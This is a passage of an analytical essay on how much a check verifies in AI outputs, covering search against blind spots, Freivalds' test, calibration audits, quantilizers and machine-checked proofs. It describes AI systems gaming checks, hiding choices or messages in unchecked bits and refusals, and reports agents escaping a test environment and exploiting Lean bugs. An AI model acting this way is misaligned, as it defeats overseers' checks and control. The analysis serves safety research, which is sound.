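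The 5% result assumes that errors can be corrected at any moment, so the correction rate can grow without limit. If corrections happen in rounds instead, the chance of correcting an error in a round cannot exceed 1, and adding partners cannot bring the false share below 7%. Gutiérrez gives both formulas and notes that some targets cannot be reached under the second.

Neither version includes the shared blind spot from the earlier part of the paper. If 5% of new errors are invisible to every partner, only the network itself can correct them, at its own rate of 0.05. Even in the version without rounds, about 7% of statements then remain false with unlimited partners. One of the paper's main claims, that a small chance of peer review is enough to make most statements true, still holds with these numbers. Very low error rates would require the partners to share almost no blind spots.

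### An author that looks for the blind spots

A false-pass rate is an average over some collection of bad outputs, and the author may not pick from that collection at random. Suppose a fixed 20-bit check passes one bad candidate in 2²⁰, or about a million. An author that can run the check in private can try bad candidates one after another. In 2²⁰ tries, it will find one that passes on average, and it has a 63% chance of finding at least one. At 10,000 tries per second, 2²⁰ tries take less than two minutes.

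The reader sees only the candidate that passed, so a pass is now weak evidence. If a bad author gets a pass 63% of the time, a pass gives at most log₂(1/0.63), or about 0.7, bits of evidence. Each time the author doubles the number of candidates tried, that evidence falls by roughly one bit.

This can happen without any bad intentions on the author's part. A training process that rewards whatever passes will also find the blind spots, because outputs in them get rewarded. This is the weak point in jsteinhardt's proposal to train an AI system against a network that imitates the judge. The network can give thousands of verdicts per second, where the person needed ten hours for one, but it also lets an optimizer search for plans that the network wrongly approves. jsteinhardt adds that a very sophisticated AI system could model people accurately enough to predict what they would approve, and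 could then search for their blind spots in the same way.

A mild search does less damage. Suppose a company has an AI system write five essays praising the company and picks the one with the highest score from a sentiment classifier, a program that rates how positive a text is. That selection uses at most 2.3 bits, and the result is probably a normal essay. The highest-scoring text among all possible texts might be the word "good" repeated several hundred times.

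Readers can defend themselves with a check that the author has never been able to run, used only once, on the final output. The better the author can guess the check, the less this helps. Readers can also accept only outputs for which an exact check exists. A commenter under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* says people can do this in chess and mathematics by restricting an AI system to legal moves or to proofs, but expects no such restriction to be available for plans such as founding a ten-trillion-dollar company.

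### Freivalds' test

Some checks have a false-pass rate that no search can exploit. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a famous one in 1977. The author has multiplied two large square tables of numbers, the matrices A and B, and sends the product C. The reader wants to know whether C is right without doing the multiplication again, and proceeds as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each column of C and write down a list r of zeros and ones.
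2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two results differ.

If C is right, the results always agree. If C is wrong, they differ with probability at least 1/2. To see why, let D be the difference between the true product and C. Some entry of D is not zero, say the one in row i and column j. The results agree in row i only if the sum of that row's entries, each multiplied by its column's coin toss, is zero. With every other coin fixed, switching the coin for column j from 0 to 1 changes the sum by the nonzero entry, so at most one of the two outcomes can make the sum zero.

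For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the author sends a C with 51 in place of 50. If the coins give r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43) and the reader misses the error. If they give (0, 1), the reader gets (22, 50) from A and B but (22, 51) from C, and rejects C. Of the four possible lists, (0, 1) and (1, 1) reveal the error.

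After twenty rounds with fresh coins, a wrong product passes with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The bounds for each round multiply because the coins are independent, which the reader can ensure without knowing anything about the author. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the usual method of computing the product takes a billion multiplications, while twenty rounds of the test take at most 60 million.

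Searching in private no longer helps the author, because every wrong product passes each round with probability at most 1/2. To try again, the author has to send the reader another product, and the reader will see the failures. A correct product never fails, so a single failure proves that the product was wrong.

| What a bad author does | Bits from passing a fixed 20-bit check | Bits from passing 20 rounds of Freivalds' test |
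|---|---|---|
| Sends a random bad answer | 20 | at least 20 |
| Tries 2²⁰ bad answers in private and sends one that passes, if any | 0.7 | at least 20 |
| Sends the reader 2²⁰ bad answers until one passes | 0.7 | at least 0.7 |

If the reader is willing to consider a million answers, the chance that at least one wrong answer passes is again one in a million after 40 rounds.

The guarantee fails if the author can predict the coin tosses, because it could then choose a wrong C whose errors cancel out for those lists. So the reader has to toss the coins after receiving C, just as the reader of a spot-checkable proof must choose which positions to check after the author has fixed the text. The guarantee also covers only whether C is the product of A and B. Nobody has a similar test for plans to cure cancer that every bad plan would fail at least half the time.

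### Knowing how often a check fails

For Freivalds' test, a proof gives the false-pass rate. For most other checks, the reader has to measure it by running the check on outputs known to be bad. Three million bad outputs with no false pass would give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. The plan example calls for a check that passes only one bad plan in 10¹², and confirming that rate the same way would take three trillion bad plans. The result would apply only to the kind of bad outputs tested, so it would not cover an author that searches for outputs that pass the check.

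*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) studies a related problem: how many questions with known answers an auditor needs to check an AI system's calibration. A system is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 90% of the questions where it claims 90% confidence. The auditor measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Wang proves that even the best method needs roughly Lε/δ³ questions in the worst case to measure this gap to within δ, where ε is the system's error rate and L limits how fast the gap can change as the stated confidence changes. The proof assumes that the system's confidence scores cluster near its accuracy, and the result ignores constant and logarithmic factors.

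Wang sums this up as "better models are harder to audit". But ε is in the numerator, so at a fixed precision, auditing a better model takes fewer questions. The slogan is true only if the auditor demands more precision as the model improves, and Wang does set δ in proportion to ε. With L = 1, the formula gives:

| Error rate | Questions for a precision of 0.02 | Questions for a precision of half the error rate |
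|---|---|---|
| 16% | 20,000 | about 310 |
| 5% | 6,250 | 3,200 |
| 1% | 1,250 | 80,000 |

The right-hand column suits an aircraft system, where a change from 1% to 0.5% matters a lot. The middle column is enough for someone who only wants to know whether to trust a stated confidence to within two percentage points, and for them better models are easier to audit. Wang also shows that auditors who can choose which confidence levels to test need only about ε/δ² questions. For an error rate of 16% and a precision of 0.02, that is 400 instead of 20,000.

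Another of Wang's results would be more serious for checking. It states that no judge can estimate a system's calibration without known answers, "regardless of" how capable the judge is, and Wang applies this to LLMs that grade other LLMs. The proof imagines two worlds in which the system gets the same questions and gives the same answers with the same confidence. In one world it is well calibrated, and in the other it is not. A judge who sees only the questions and answers must give the same estimate in both worlds, and so is badly wrong in at least one of them. (The proof sets the error at 1/2 by using a calibration gap of 1 at high confidence, which would require an accuracy above 100%. Comparing a system that is right 95% of the time with one that is always wrong repairs it, and gives an error of about 0.47.)

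This argument works for questions about facts that the judge has no way of knowing. It fails for factoring, because the two worlds cannot both exist. 83 is a factor of 8,051 in every world, and a judge who can divide can confirm this. The argument fails for any other problem with a reliable check, since running the check produces the known answers that the theorem assumes are missing. The theorem also doesn't apply to a judge who happens to know the relevant facts.

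Wang also argues that auditing a chain of steps takes exponentially more effort as the chain gets longer, so that ten steps with L = 2 take 1,024 times as much effort as one step. The proof shows that L for the whole chain is *at most* about the product of the values for the steps, so many chains could take far less effort to audit. The paper lists this worst-case assumption among its limitations. In its experiment with a real two-step chain, L was 2.16 times the value for a single model, but two steps cannot show how the effort grows over ten.

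All of these results concern averages over many questions, which a reader who can check each output does not need. Suppose an author gives the wrong factor of a number 30% of the time but always claims to be certain. The author is badly calibrated, but a reader who divides correctly before using each answer will catch every wrong factor.

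## Judging what the unchecked bits can do in the world

Even a flawless check confirms only that an output solves the problem the reader stated. In 1928 the chemist Thomas Midgley was looking for a refrigerant that was neither flammable nor toxic, and he and his colleagues chose dichlorodifluoromethane, the first Freon. In 1930 he showed an audience of chemists that it met both requirements by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the class of gases it belongs to, drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, a danger nobody had thought to check for in 1930.

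### Effects that nobody stated

A defender of item 30 can build on cases like this without appealing to novelty, by using the two items before it in Yudkowsky's list (in the copy that MIRI hosts). Yudkowsky argues in item 28 that an AGI smarter than people in some domain searches options they would never consider, so they cannot foresee everything its outputs will cause. He adds in item 29 that the outputs act through "a huge, not-fully-known-to-us domain (the real world)", and that people cannot tell by inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good.

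The defence is then that the check covers the stated problem, while the danger comes from effects that nobody stated. A reader can confirm that a molecule blocks a virus and still not know what it does to the liver after ten years. Factors and proofs can still be easy to check under this defence, as when a reader confirms that 83 divides 8,051.

On its own, the defence would apply equally to human inventions, which people use without ever foreseeing all their effects. Yudkowsky demands more of an AGI because of item 3 of the list, that people get no second try after a mistake that kills everyone. The world did get a second try with CFCs, because governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. So the defence is strong for outputs whose worst effects are irreversible and much weaker for the rest.

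Watching what happens and then correcting it may also fail. In item 18, Yudkowsky points out that some outputs fool or destroy the people who would be watching. In item 19, he gives the example of a webcam, where nobody knows a test on the picture that passes only if the people outside the frame are safe.

### The author's choice and the reader's ignorance

An output that passes a correct check can do harm because its author chose it to do harm, or because the reader didn't know what a correct answer would lead to. Midgley did not want to destroy ozone, so the harm came only from ignorance. If an AI system had known which of the suitable fluids destroy ozone and had picked one of them on purpose, the harm would have come from its choice.

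When a problem, such as factoring 8,051, has only one acceptable answer, the author has no choice of answer, but the reader still doesn't know what that answer will lead to.

The author also still decides whether to answer. Suppose a reader asks 1,000 questions with one right answer each, and ten of those answers would do harm. An author that answers every question sends ten harmful answers, and a malicious author cannot send more. But it can withhold an answer that would have prevented harm. For example, if criminals have locked a hospital's files with a key that depends on N, an author that knows the factor can do damage by staying silent.

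Refusals can also add up to a message, as they did for the theorem oracle. A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* wonders whether an AI could conquer the world in "one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less". At one bit per question, sending a kilobyte would take about 8,000 questions.

### How far choice can raise the risk

The harm that the author's choice adds has a limit. Suppose a check leaves S = 2ᵏ acceptable answers, and so k unchecked bits. Let b(x) be the probability that using answer x leads to some bad outcome. If the reader picked one of the S answers at random, the probability of the bad outcome would be the average of all the b(x), which we can call the base rate r. The author cannot do worse than send the most dangerous answer, and that answer cannot be more dangerous than all S of them added together. So

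$$P(\text{bad}) \;\le\; \max_x b(x) \;\le\; \sum_x b(x) \;=\; S \cdot r \;=\; 2^k\, r$$

The author can make the bad outcome at most 2ᵏ times as likely as it would be under a random acceptable answer. The table shows this limit for three base rates.

| Unchecked bits | Base rate of one in a billion | Base rate of one in a million | Base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one in a billion | one in a million | 1% |
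| 1 | two in a billion | two in a million | 2% |
| 10 | about one in a million | about 0.1% | no limit |
| 20 | about 0.1% | no limit | no limit |
| 30 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

With 30 unchecked bits, the author can choose among more than a billion answers, so even a base rate of one in a billion gives no protection. The 3-SAT formula with eight million solutions leaves 23 bits unchecked, which would raise a base rate of one in a billion to 0.8%.

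The limit holds even if the author knows far more than the reader. Suppose eight drugs pass a test, and the reader believes there is a one in 1,000 chance that exactly one of them is toxic, without knowing which. A drug picked at random is toxic with probability one in 8,000. An author that knows which drug is toxic can send it whenever there is one, which happens one time in 1,000. That is eight times the base rate, the most the formula allows for three bits. The same proof works because, in each possible state of the world, the harm from the worst answer is at most the sum of the harms from all the answers, and this is still true after averaging over the states.

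The formula also applies to the size of a harm. Suppose a disaster would kill eight billion people and a random acceptable answer causes it one time in a billion. The expected number of deaths is eight, and an author with ten unchecked bits can raise it to at most 8,192.

Asking several questions weakens the protection. Suppose a reader asks ten questions, each with eight acceptable answers, and a disaster requires one particular combination of all ten answers. Random answers would produce that combination about once in a billion times (1 in 8¹⁰), but an author that plans ahead can produce it every time, using only three unchecked bits per question. The reader therefore has to count the unchecked bits in all the answers that could work together.

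The base rate is the weakest part of this judgment. Showing by trial that it is below one in a billion would take about three billion harmless uses, and a harm that kills everyone cannot be tested this way. Any estimate therefore has to come from an argument about why harmful answers should be rare.

### Choosing at random among good answers

*How to safely use an optimizer* argues that an answer that secretly serves some other goal has to be highly optimized for that goal, and that highly optimized answers are rare. In the post's example, 16 random constraints leave about 7 bits unchecked, and the 2ᵏ limit gives the same 0.15% risk as counting the harmful answers that satisfy the constraints.

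Jessica Taylor had earlier used a similar idea to design an AI system, which she calls a quantilizer, that limits how strongly it optimizes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes a quantilizer as starting with a fairly safe distribution of actions, such as what people would do. It then ranks the actions by how well they score on the stated goal and picks at random from the top 10% or 1%. A system that maximizes its score might crash the stock market to profit from it, but a quantilizer is unlikely to do so if people hardly ever would.

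The guarantee follows from the definition. A 10% quantilizer takes only actions in the top tenth, each at most ten times as often as the base distribution does, so its expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. For a 1% quantilizer the limit is 100 times, and for one that takes the top 2⁻ᵏ share it is again 2ᵏ times. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm scores higher on the stated goal.

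A reader can apply this to an untrusted author by drawing 1,024 plans at random from what people would propose and letting the author pick one. This gives the author ten bits of choice, and there is a 63% chance that at least one of the plans is among the best 1 in 1,024. The risk is at most 1,024 times that of a typical human plan. This works if harmful plans are much rarer than good ones. If only one human plan in 10¹⁰ is good, the reader needs about 33 bits of selection to find it, and the limit on the risk rises to 10¹⁰ times the base rate. That limit is reassuring only if harmful plans are far rarer than one in 10¹⁰.

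The guarantee also requires that benefits not hide harms in the average. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits what a designer wants into a stated part and an unstated part. The guarantee needs a ceiling on how good the unstated part can be. Suppose half of people's actions have unstated benefits worth 1,000 points and the other half do unstated harm worth 1,000. The average of zero looks safe, but a quantilizer that takes the top half by stated score may pick exactly the harmful actions. Carey shows that without any ceiling or floor on the unstated part, only plain imitation of people has a guarantee.

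Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks, a mix of video games and simulations. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but its stated reward was how far it leaned forward. The system that maximized this reward fell over. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better by the true measure than the maximizing system. A 1% quantilizer also clearly beat imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the conditions for the guarantee held. Carey's quantilizers were networks trained on a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games, so they only approximated the ones in the theorem.

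*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal of quantilizers with a heap of apples. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very probably fine. It also warns that any sufficiently rich space of options is bound to contain some that carry out adversarial strategies, and that a powerful search for the best option may find them.

### When harmful answers are common

In a comment on *How to safely use an optimizer*, the user gwern objects that many harmful answers are not rare, because things go wrong by default. In gwern's example, an honest AI system writes a plan to cure cancer that uses rented computers and a database, but the plan does not mention setting a password on the database. The reader runs the plan, strangers find the open database within hours, and copies of the AI system spread across the internet without anyone having planned it. Dozens of other plans from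 the same system would have had the same omission, so picking one of them at random would not have helped.

gwern then gives the author one bit to choose with. The plan can use either of two respectable databases, one of which in gwern's account has a history of insecure default settings, and a malicious author always picks that one. This doesn't break the 2ᵏ limit. If half of all acceptable plans use the insecure database, the base rate is already 50%, and one bit can double it to certainty.

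The post's writer answers that this would take more than one bit in his scheme, where one unchecked bit is a choice between two complete plans that survive the random constraints. If half of the acceptable plans are insecure, at least one of two random survivors is insecure 75% of the time. The choice between the two therefore adds 25 percentage points of risk, and the other 50 are there because the reader didn't ask for a secure database. If only one plan in 1,000 were insecure, the same choice would raise the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%. He adds that a reader can prevent the leak by keeping the AI system on a separate computer with no internet connection.

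Another commenter doubts that harmful answers could be rare among pivotal acts, because most such acts at some point involve technology that could easily take over the world. The post's writer concedes that his method suits only modest goals, and that asking for 10³⁰ paperclips would not go well. Harmful answers are also not rare in the smaller case of CFCs, where several close relatives of Midgley's gas pass the same check and also destroy ozone. The chemical stability that keeps them from burning or poisoning anyone also lets them survive until they reach the stratosphere.

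### A 50-bit password

A few bits can also have very large effects if the world already contains something that responds to them. Engineers who study control have a theorem that seems to rule this out. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare a controller that measures a system before acting on it with one that acts blindly. They measure success by how much the controller reduces the system's entropy, that is, how much less uncertain its final state is:

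$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

The left side is the reduction with measurement. The right side contains the largest reduction blind control can achieve and the information the controller C has about the state X. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can press a switch that reverses it. Pressing it blindly leaves the odds at 50/50. A controller that looks first can ensure the lamp ends up off, so one bit of information gives one bit of control. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* summarizes the theorem by stating that each bit gathered gives at most one bit of improvement.

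John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether this holds generally. He measured control by the number of bits someone can write into an outcome, which is related to optimization power. He first conjectured that one bit of observation gives at most one extra bit of control, then found a counterexample. A channel transmits a million-bit message only if the sender also submits the correct password, which is 50 random bits. Otherwise it outputs all zeros. A sender without the password has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, and so transmits less than a billionth of a bit on average. A sender who knows the password transmits a million bits, so 50 bits of knowledge add a million bits of control.

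This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, because its term for blind control is a maximum over all possible starting situations. In one of them the password is known for certain, so even a blind controller can send a million bits. The theorem then limits the informed controller to about a million and fifty bits, which gives no protection. It also covers only a single action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for several steps "very weak", since it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the limit, and others may break it.

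The 2ᵏ limit still holds in this example. If a disaster needs a particular 50-bit string, a random string causes it with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, while an author that knows the string and has 50 unchecked bits can cause it with certainty. Fifty bits are about six characters of ordinary computer text, far less than the freedom an author has in writing a page. To estimate base rates, a reader has to know which strings do something special, and passwords work because most people don't know them. An author could also use its choice among acceptable answers to carry content that the reader never notices.

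### Facts that no check reaches

A reader might try to reduce the danger by checking the unstated effects too. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has used the idea of inaccessible information to explain why this is hard. He calls information accessible if people can check it using other accessible information, or if a model trained on things they can check would report it correctly without further training. All other information is inaccessible.

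For example, people can train a model to predict what Alice will say next and score it against what she says. To predict well, the model may need a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking, but nobody can check a report of her thoughts for accuracy. The trainers could reward reports that sound plausible and are consistent with each other, but a model could then earn a perfect score by giving whatever answers it predicts the trainers will reward. This may even be easier to learn than translating its picture of Alice into honest words. Adding more checks doesn't help by itself, because the model can predict their results too.

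The same goes for whether a plan will leave people in a good position ten years from now. Christiano imagines a company that decides everything by short experiments on things it can easily measure. It would neglect the rest, such as code quality and customer goodwill. He also argues that people can use AI for their own long-term good only if one particular quantity, how well things are going for them, is accessible, whereas an AI system with other ambitions becomes dangerous if any long-term goal is accessible, such as the number of paperclips.

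Counting bits doesn't detect inaccessible information. A yes-or-no answer to "Is Alice happy?" carries at most one bit, yet nobody can fully check it. By contrast, one division checks all 1,013 bits in a factor of a 2,048-bit key.

Inaccessible effects can also become accessible. The effect of CFCs on ozone was out of reach in 1930, but chemists could calculate it by 1974. Christiano leaves open whether long-term predictions are accessible, since a model that learns to predict the next day might also predict the next year. If many effects can become accessible in this way, readers can check for them before using an output, but only if someone thinks of testing for them, which nobody did for Midgley's gas.

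### "Nothing bad ever happens"

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, trace the difficulty to the logical form of what the reader wants to know. One example proves an existence claim such as "this number has a factor." A universal claim such as "nothing bad ever happens" can be refuted by one harmful case, but no finite list of harmless cases can prove it.

Kang and Kim compare two events at OpenAI. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased model escaped an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, but each test covered only one way of trying to escape. In October, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by another unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. One accepted proof is enough to show that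 a theorem is provable. Kang and Kim argue that both systems worked in the same way: a statistical model proposed candidates, and a mechanical check kept those that passed, which in July were working attacks.

They also prove that a better model doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a program looks for attacks on whatever software it receives, and gives up after a number of attempts that it can calculate in advance. Any attack it finds is real, but it wrongly reports none for infinitely many pieces of software. If there were only finitely many such errors, adding a list of them to the program would let it decide for all software whether an attack exists, which Turing's theorem rules out.

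Kang and Kim concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite and a program could in principle go through all their states. But they point out that a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states, too many for anyone to examine. In practice, then, checks can cover only some of the states, whether or not the theorem applies.

This argument supports item 30 better than novelty does, but it applies equally to plans that people write themselves, since nobody can test those against every future event either. The AGI's plan differs because it may rest on facts people don't know, so their experience with human plans is a poor guide to how often plans like the AGI's cause harm.

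A proof can cover every case without checking each one. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, and the bad event is that it shows 7. The counter starts even, and adding 2 keeps it even, so it never shows 7. Engineers prove much larger programs safe in the same way, by finding a property that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad event. If an author sends such a proof with a program, the reader can check the proof mechanically.

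The proof protects the reader only if several other things are true. The proof-checker must not accept invalid proofs. Kang and Kim report that Lean's developers recently fixed several such faults, one of which an OpenAI agent had turned into two ways of proving a falsehood. The theory behind the proof must be free of contradictions. The formal definition of a bad event must also include what people fear. For example, a proof that a gas neither burns nor poisons would not have ruled out damage to ozone.

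Finally, the mathematical model must match the system that people use. The July environment had a service for fetching software packages. The testers treated this service as a channel for that purpose only, but attackers could also make it send their own requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that the agents would still have escaped even with a valid proof of safety for the testers' model.

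## Applying the count to AI-written proofs, code and plans

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies published more mathematics than people could read, some of it in a form that computers can check. Machine-checked proofs are the easiest real outputs to count bits for. Code is harder because tests usually cover only a few of its possible inputs, and plans are harder still because many of their effects appear only after someone carries them out.

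### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, and many results about prime numbers depend on it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in Lean instead of a conventional paper.

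Lean is a proof assistant. Its kernel, a small part of the program, checks that every step of a proof follows from a few logical axioms. The day after the announcement, the non-profit that develops Lean reported that it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

Suppose each line carries ten bits for a reader who knows Lean, which is only a guess. The proof then contains 170 million new bits. Lean's check shows that these lines prove the formal statement, but many other texts would also have passed. If the author had one free yes/no choice per hundred lines, such as which of two lemmas to put first, the check would leave 170,000 bits undetermined.

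These open bits matter to readers who want to learn a method from the proof, but they hardly matter to someone who uses only the theorem. A number theorist who already believed the hypothesis gets only a fraction of a bit from learning that it is true, and the check confirms that it is. This reader can then delete all 17 million lines and keep only the result. It is safer to run the check on an isolated machine, because a Lean file can run programs while Lean compiles it.

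The reader also has to trust the checker. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian report on the checks, reports that the proof has 175,187 modules, all of which compiled without errors. Several independent checkers accepted it, but other checks were still running on 22 November.

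### Whether the formal statement means what people think

Lean cannot tell whether the formal statement is the one the reader had in mind. Take the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Only the first of these two lines expresses it:

```
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → (p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime)
```

The first line means that for every number N there is a larger number p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. The second means that for every N there is a p such that, if p is larger than N, then p and p + 2 are both prime. Choosing p equal to N proves the second statement, because the condition is then false and logicians count an "if" statement with a false condition as true. Lean would quickly accept this proof, and a careless reader might think it settled the conjecture.

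The reader therefore still has something to check, but much less than the proof. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state in Lean, using definitions from Mathlib, a large public library of formal mathematics. According to *Гипотеза Римана*, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed separately that Alpöge's statement matches the accepted one, and two independent tools compared all five of his main theorems with their intended statements. It is harder to check that a formal statement matches the intended one when an AI system writes the definitions as well as the proof, because fewer people have examined those definitions.

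There was a different mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In September 2026, OpenAI published a written proof that solutions of these equations can break down, together with a Lean version. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

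*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. It also proves that resolving ambiguities in written mathematics, which any faithful translation into Lean requires, is in general harder than deciding whether programs stop. That theorem concerns every possible text, so it does not prevent people from settling what one short statement means.

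The mismatch does not refute the theorem either. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs. If so, the check settled the bits of one proof but confirmed only the conclusion of the other. This does not affect readers who use only the theorem, but anyone who studies the paper to learn how the argument works is relying on text that Lean never checked.

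### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which fall into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems. Most results followed one fixed procedure and took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced rules for recording revisions.

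Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn papers and a construction that the other two relied on. Zvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three came from a group without Lean proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs.

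Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this counts only the mistakes people found in the first day, so it is not an error rate. The share of results checked by machine is a better guide. At the end of November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

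Human experts have to check these unformalised results, but they have limited time and sometimes pass incorrect proofs. One of the manuscripts proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reports on a Financial Times interview with the number theorist Dongryul Kim, who says the result has spared him several technical difficulties in his own work. He does not know whether anyone understands the proof, and as of late November nobody had verified it. So a useful output can go unchecked, as the pessimistic argument predicts, but the obstacle here is the proof's length and obscurity. Formalising the proof would let Kim rely on the theorem without changing how new it is to him.

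The published collection also depends on which problems the model solved. If each family answers one problem, and the model could have solved all 4,000, its choice of which 372 to answer could carry up to about 1,800 bits. Nothing suggests that it made such a choice, and failure is a much simpler explanation for the missing answers. But OpenAI has not published the problems the model failed to solve. Sutherland thinks it should, because that is how open science works, and the list would also help readers judge whether the gaps look like ordinary failures.

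OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, is an extreme case because outside readers had no proof to check. In late October, the company announced that its model had proved that the theory exists in a rigorous mathematical sense, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists decided what to do with it.

### Grading how far a proof has been checked

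*From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) proposes grading the two parts of a computer-assisted proof separately, with an A grade for the analytical reasoning and an N grade for the computation.

| Grade | Analytical reasoning (A) | Computation (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has checked it completely | The proof does not depend on any |
| 1 | The authors or their collaborators checked it | Ordinary numerical evidence, such as a simulation |
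| 2 | An independent expert checked it | A rigorous certificate, such as one in exact arithmetic |
| 3 | A proof assistant checked it | Someone reproduced the certificate independently, or a proof assistant checked it too |

A result can be trusted only as far as its weakest necessary part. One of Tian and Narayanan's cases concerns a communication line that silently drops some of the bits people send. Dimitris Papailiopoulos used several AI systems to calculate the line's capacity to within a hundredth of a bit. The computations come with rigorous certificates (N-2), but he wrote that he did not fully understand the proof connecting them to the capacity. Tian and Narayanan infer a grade of A-0 and treat the result as provisional. Computing more decimal places would not settle whether the computed number is the line's capacity.

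The sample contains 24 results or parts of results in information theory. Seven reach A-3, and for another seven the authors or their collaborators checked the reasoning. One gets an inferred A-0, and the public record does not support any grade for the other nine. The sample is small and illustrative, so these shares don't generalize to all AI-assisted mathematics. They do show that "an AI system proved it" can mean anything from a complete machine check to no documented check.

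The sample also includes a theorem with several known proofs, the Courtade–Kumar conjecture. According to the conjecture, no one-bit summary of a string of random bits reveals more about a noisy copy of the string than one of the original bits does. Three groups published different AI-assisted proofs in September 2026, and OpenAI's collection contains another manuscript with the result. Someone who only wants to know whether the conjecture is true can use any of them, but Tian and Narayanan point out that a second proof of a theorem does not check the steps of the first.

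OpenAI's collection also shows why grades should apply to individual claims. Its Courtade–Kumar manuscript has a Lean proof and gets A-3. A companion manuscript proves a related conjecture about a different measure of information, but the Lean code does not cover that proof, so it gets no A grade.

### A program that passes 1,000 tests

Suppose a user asks for a program that takes a 32-bit number and answers yes or no. There are 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs, and each could have either answer, so specifying the whole function takes about 4.3 billion bits. Testing one input checks one bit. After tests on 1,000 different inputs, 4,294,966,296 bits remain unchecked. If the user considered every function equally likely, passing all the tests would give no reason to expect a right answer on any other input.

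Real programs are much more predictable than that, because the functions people want usually have short descriptions. Suppose the reader knows that the right function comes from a program of at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 characters. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰¹ programs are that short, so the reader starts with only about 10,000 bits of uncertainty. A yes/no test removes at most one bit on average, so 1,000 tests leave about 9,000.

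An author who has seen the tests can exploit this by writing a program that scrambles each input into 1,010 random-looking bits, counts the ones in certain positions, and answers yes if the count is odd. Finding positions that give the right answer on all 1,000 test inputs means solving 1,000 linear equations with 1,010 unknowns, which almost always have a solution that a computer can find quickly. The program passes every test and fits easily within 10,000 bits, but it is right only about half the time on other inputs.

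Random tests that the reader draws after receiving the program prevent this trick. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 1,000 such tests only about once in 23,000 tries, so a pass gives up to 14.5 bits of evidence against an error rate that high. A large enough set of random tests works even if the author sees it in advance. With 700,000 random tests, almost certainly no program of 10,000 bits or less that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes them all, because there are too few programs that short for one to pass by luck.

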